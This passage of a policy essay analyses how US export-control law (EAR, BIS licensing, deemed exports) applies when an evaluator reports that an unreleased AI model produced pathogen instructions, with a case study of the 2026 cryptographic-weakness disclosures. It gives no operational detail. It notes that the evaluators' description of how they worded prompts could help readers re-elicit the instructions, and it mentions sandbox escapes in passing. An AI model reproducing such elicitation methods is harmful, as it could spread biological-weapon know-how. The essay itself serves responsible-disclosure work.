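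### Five routes for parts A, B and C

In the table, the foreign regulator is the ministry in Brasília. Part A is the main finding, and part B contains the general methods and scores.

| Route | Export status | Remaining legal exposure | Who learns what | Danger if part C spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish everything | No license needed; all three parts are outside the EAR once public | Contract and trade-secret claims; a possible BIS letter before posting | Everyone learns everything | Part C has already spread, and nobody can recall it |
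| Publish A and B, withhold C | No license for A and B; C stays controlled | Contract and trade-secret claims over A and B | The public learns of the danger but cannot check the instructions | High, but only after a leak from the nonprofit |
| Give everything to a US authority inside the United States | Not an export | Contract claims; a deemed export if a foreign person sees C | US officials learn everything and decide whom to tell | High, after a leak from the agency or careless sharing |
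| Send A and B to the ministry, without C | No license | Contract claims; a violation if staff reveal details from C in later calls | The ministry learns of the danger and how the nonprofit tested for it | High, but only after a leak from the nonprofit |
| Seek a license or BIS advice before sending C | No export of C until BIS grants a license | Contract claims; penalties for sending C early or breaking license conditions | BIS and other US agencies see C first, and the ministry perhaps months later | High, after a leak from the ministry, where US authorities have less control |

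Publishing everything is the simplest route under export law but the worst one for this appendix. It would make sense if the instructions in part C were already available elsewhere in the same detail, or if people had to read them to protect themselves, but neither is true.

Some danger remains even if the nonprofit withholds part C, because part B describes in general terms how the evaluators worded their prompts. If the developer later released the model with the same weak safeguards, readers of part B might get something close to part C from it. The nonprofit should therefore check how specific part B is and warn the developer before posting it.

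The nonprofit could also combine these routes. It could send parts A and B to Brasília today, give part C to a US agency, and apply for a license in case the ministry needs the full text. This is probably the best plan for an urgent warning, because the ministry can start asking the developer questions while BIS considers the application.

Each extra copy of part C is another place it could leak from. Hurel and colleagues list accidental exposure and stolen credentials among the risks of giving outside evaluators access to a model. The safeguards they draw on include need-to-know access, sharing as little data as possible and time limits. A sender could handle an appendix the same way, for example by letting two named officials read it for a week and sending only the steps they need to judge.

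### What the exclusions do not excuse

An exclusion removes only the EAR's restrictions. Evaluators usually test unreleased models under a contract, and a confidentiality clause may forbid them to publish even part A, which export law does not restrict.

Trade-secret law may protect a company's test results and methods whether or not they count as "technology" under the export controls. Federal law gives immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity provision does not mention foreign regulators.

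Someone with a security clearance has usually promised to submit writing for review before publishing it. Under Executive Order 13526, the government can classify only information that it owns, produces or controls, so a private finding is not automatically classified. Other laws can still restrict private findings. The Atomic Energy Act restricts nuclear-weapon data, and the Patent Office can order an inventor to keep a patent application secret.

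### When a report to a US body is not an export

Giving part C to CAISI, the federal testing body, is not an export if the file stays in the United States and only US persons see it. The same applies to giving it to a congressional committee or a state health department, although they may not have a safe place to keep pathogen instructions.

If the nonprofit emails part C to the US embassy in Brasília, the file still leaves the country, so the nonprofit needs a license or a license exception.

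The nationality of the people in the room matters too, because people working with a US agency may not be US citizens. If a visiting Brazilian scientist without a green card joins the CAISI briefing and reads part C, the nonprofit has probably made a deemed export to Brazil. It can avoid this by asking who will attend, or by presenting parts A and B to the whole group and showing part C only to staff whose status the agency has confirmed.

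Agencies also pass information on. A nonprofit that gives an agency part C, knowing that an official will simply forward it to Brasília, is using the agency to deliver it there and should not assume that giving it to the agency first offers protection. The nonprofit should also attach a cover note stating the limits on forwarding, as it would for the UK institute.

### The cryptographic weaknesses found in 2026

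Anthropic and OpenAI recently made this kind of report to the US government about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement on December 5, 2026, the companies disclosed that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models (Anthropic and OpenAI, 2026). They consulted the government on what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods.

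*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that private talks had been under way since the summer. The companies told CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA), the US code-breaking agency, that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. Google did so too, to a lesser extent.

In effect, the companies published their part A and gave the government their part C. A statement that a weakness exists is not technology, but the method for exploiting it might be, because the encryption entries on the control list extend to tools for breaking ciphers. Telling the NSA about the method inside the United States is not an export, but explaining it to a foreign colleague in San Francisco could be a deemed export. A license exception might cover that. The companies' statement does not mention export law, so there is no sign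 that the EAR made them withhold anything.

The public warning was useful even though it left out the method. On December 2, the government announced that some cryptography was weaker than experts had believed, and Google and the software group Mozilla then sped up their moves to stronger encryption, according to a Reuters report carried by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Organizations could act because a replacement already existed. The weaknesses do not affect the US government's "post-quantum" standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers, and Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. A health ministry that learns about part C has no comparable replacement to install.

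Reporting to the government also carried a risk of restrictions on research. Two unnamed sources told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. VandeHei found it unclear whether all of them had, and the joint statement does not announce a pause. The sources also said the NSA was considering security clearances for sensitive work and a first look at significant findings. Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. One source said some foreign cryptographers could lose access to their own research if the government classified it. Publishing the research would not lift that restriction, because the published exclusion covers only unclassified technology.

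OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted that the government should decide who sees such work and when. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, replied that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math" because foreign companies would do the research anyway.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser takes a position between the two (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She supports careful disclosure of discoveries that threaten systems in use, especially when people need time to fix them. But she distinguishes this caution from slowing down discovery itself, and doubts that mathematics will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the field, though her argument does not depend on it.

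The companies' disclosures have roughly followed her distinction. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes attacks on a proposed digital signature scheme and on a weakened version of a common cipher, neither of which affected a system in use. Anthropic told the government about weaknesses that did affect deployed cryptography and withheld the method.

Goldwasser's distinction would let the nonprofit withhold part C and keep testing models. Her doubt about containment also applies to biology, because another developer's model may soon produce the same instructions. Secrecy would then only delay access to them, but the delay is worthwhile if the ministry or the developer uses the time.

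### Asking BIS for advice

Section 748.3 of the EAR governs requests to BIS for advice. In a classification request, the applicant asks BIS which entry on the control list fits an item. BIS allows up to six items per request and wants a recommended classification, the reasons for it and enough technical detail to check it. For part C, providing that detail could mean attaching the protocol itself.

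An advisory opinion can cover other questions, including how BIS interprets an exclusion. The nonprofit could ask, for example, whether the rule on submissions to editors covers documents given to a reporter. BIS can also say whether a particular transfer needs a license and whether it would probably grant one. That answer does not commit BIS to issuing the license or settle whether another department, such as the State Department, has jurisdiction.

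BIS (1996) set deadlines of 14 calendar days for classifications and 30 for advisory opinions, but answers can take longer in practice. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Still Discussing Replacement for AI Diffusion, Seeing Lengthy Licensing Times* (2025) quotes a member of an industry advisory committee who was seeing delays with advisory opinions. Three months later, industry lawyers said they were struggling to get guidance by phone and email, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Limiting Public Access to Advisory Committees, Sparking Industry Concerns* (2025). BIS reports that its help desk answered 35,516 calls and emails in fiscal year 2025, about 4,800 more than the year before.

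Estimates of the wait for a license also differ. BIS's *Annual Report to Congress* gives an average of 62 days for about 30,500 applications in 2025. In a 2026 letter, Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, compared this with 38 days in 2023 and cited reports that BIS was holding some routine applications indefinitely.

*Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, an early 2026 survey by the Washington research institute CSIS, found much longer waits. It drew 31 substantive responses, and 56% of those who answered the question reported average reviews of more than 180 days. Respondents also complained of especially long delays for deemed exports. Most worked for large semiconductor companies, many of which sell to China, and firms with bad experiences may have been more likely to reply. The survey is therefore weak evidence of how long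 an application to send a document to a Brazilian ministry would take, but the nonprofit should plan for months rather than weeks.

The nonprofit already knows that part C needs a license for Brazil, so asking for an opinion first would mostly waste time. An opinion is more useful when the classification is in doubt, as with a new method of breaking an AI agent out of its sandbox.

An insider may be unable to use either procedure. An advisory opinion request must include a contact person's name, telephone number and full address. A question about a specific transfer must also identify the parties and include technical details, which probably belong to the employer. The immunity in trade-secret law may not help, because asking how to classify a file is not obviously reporting a violation. Being identified also carries a serious risk of retaliation. Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers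 in Beri and Baker's sample suffered retaliation, and only 13% had reported anonymously.

A lawyer could ask BIS a general question about how it interprets a rule, without naming the insider or attaching the file. The answer might settle whether a type of disclosure needs a license, but BIS could not classify a protocol it has not seen.

### Common mistakes

| Mistake | Sign |
|---|---|
| Seeking a license for a plain warning | Nobody can name an item that the text would help make or use |
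| Treating a published summary as cover for its appendix | Staff say "we already announced this" but attach pages that are not online |
| Calling a chosen group of readers the public | Somebody approves each reader, or readers must promise secrecy |
| Relying on a plan to publish that another party can stop | The contract contains an approval clause |
| Assuming that a good purpose replaces a license | The file explains why the ministry needs part C but lists no entry or country check |
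| Checking the agency but not the people present | Nobody has asked whether foreign visitors or contractors will attend |
| Revealing withheld details in a follow-up call | The caller asks for a quantity, temperature or correction missing from the public version |
| Treating favorable advice from BIS as a license | The reply says that approval is likely, and staff are preparing to send the file |
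| Treating export clearance as permission to disclose | Nobody has read the confidentiality agreement |

### Whether the law rewards the least careful disclosure

These rules are meant to keep weapons technology from spreading, but they can seem to punish caution because they restrict a confidential report more tightly than publication. The nonprofit may post part C publicly without a license, but a staff member who emails it to one Brazilian health official, knowing that this breaks the law, could go to prison.

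BIS does not require a license for published technology because the requirement could not keep people from getting it, but that does not explain why it should be so much harder to send a private warning than to publish one.

In most cases the problem does not arise. Parts A and B need no license for Brazil, and part C can go to every member of the Australia Group. But this reply is weakest when the evidence is most dangerous and the recipient is outside that group. Brazil, Singapore and China are all outside it, and they have laboratories and health services that might need to prepare.

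The nonprofit can also cut the laboratory steps and describe what they would allow someone to do. Officials can often act on that description, as the response to the cryptography warning shows. But that warning came from the US government and was backed by two leading AI companies. A small nonprofit may have to persuade a ministry that has never heard of it, while the developer insists that the instructions don't work. The ministry cannot test an unreleased model, and the nonprofit has had to remove the passages that would settle the dispute.

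A US agency can see those passages and has experts to judge them. But it may take months to tell the Brazilian government, or decide not to. It may also have its own interest in secrecy, as the NSA does with code-breaking. An insider who believes that the agency is too close to the company has even less reason to rely on it.

The license process is meant for the remaining cases, and BIS might well grant one for a recipient such as a health ministry. The process works badly when a danger could arise within days, and it hardly works at all for an employee acting alone.

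The objection therefore holds for a small but important group of reports. The prediction about behavior is less convincing, since people careful enough to want a private channel are unlikely to post a pathogen protocol online just to avoid a license application. They are more likely to send less or say nothing. The exemption for named public bodies considered earlier would address that problem without making publication harder.
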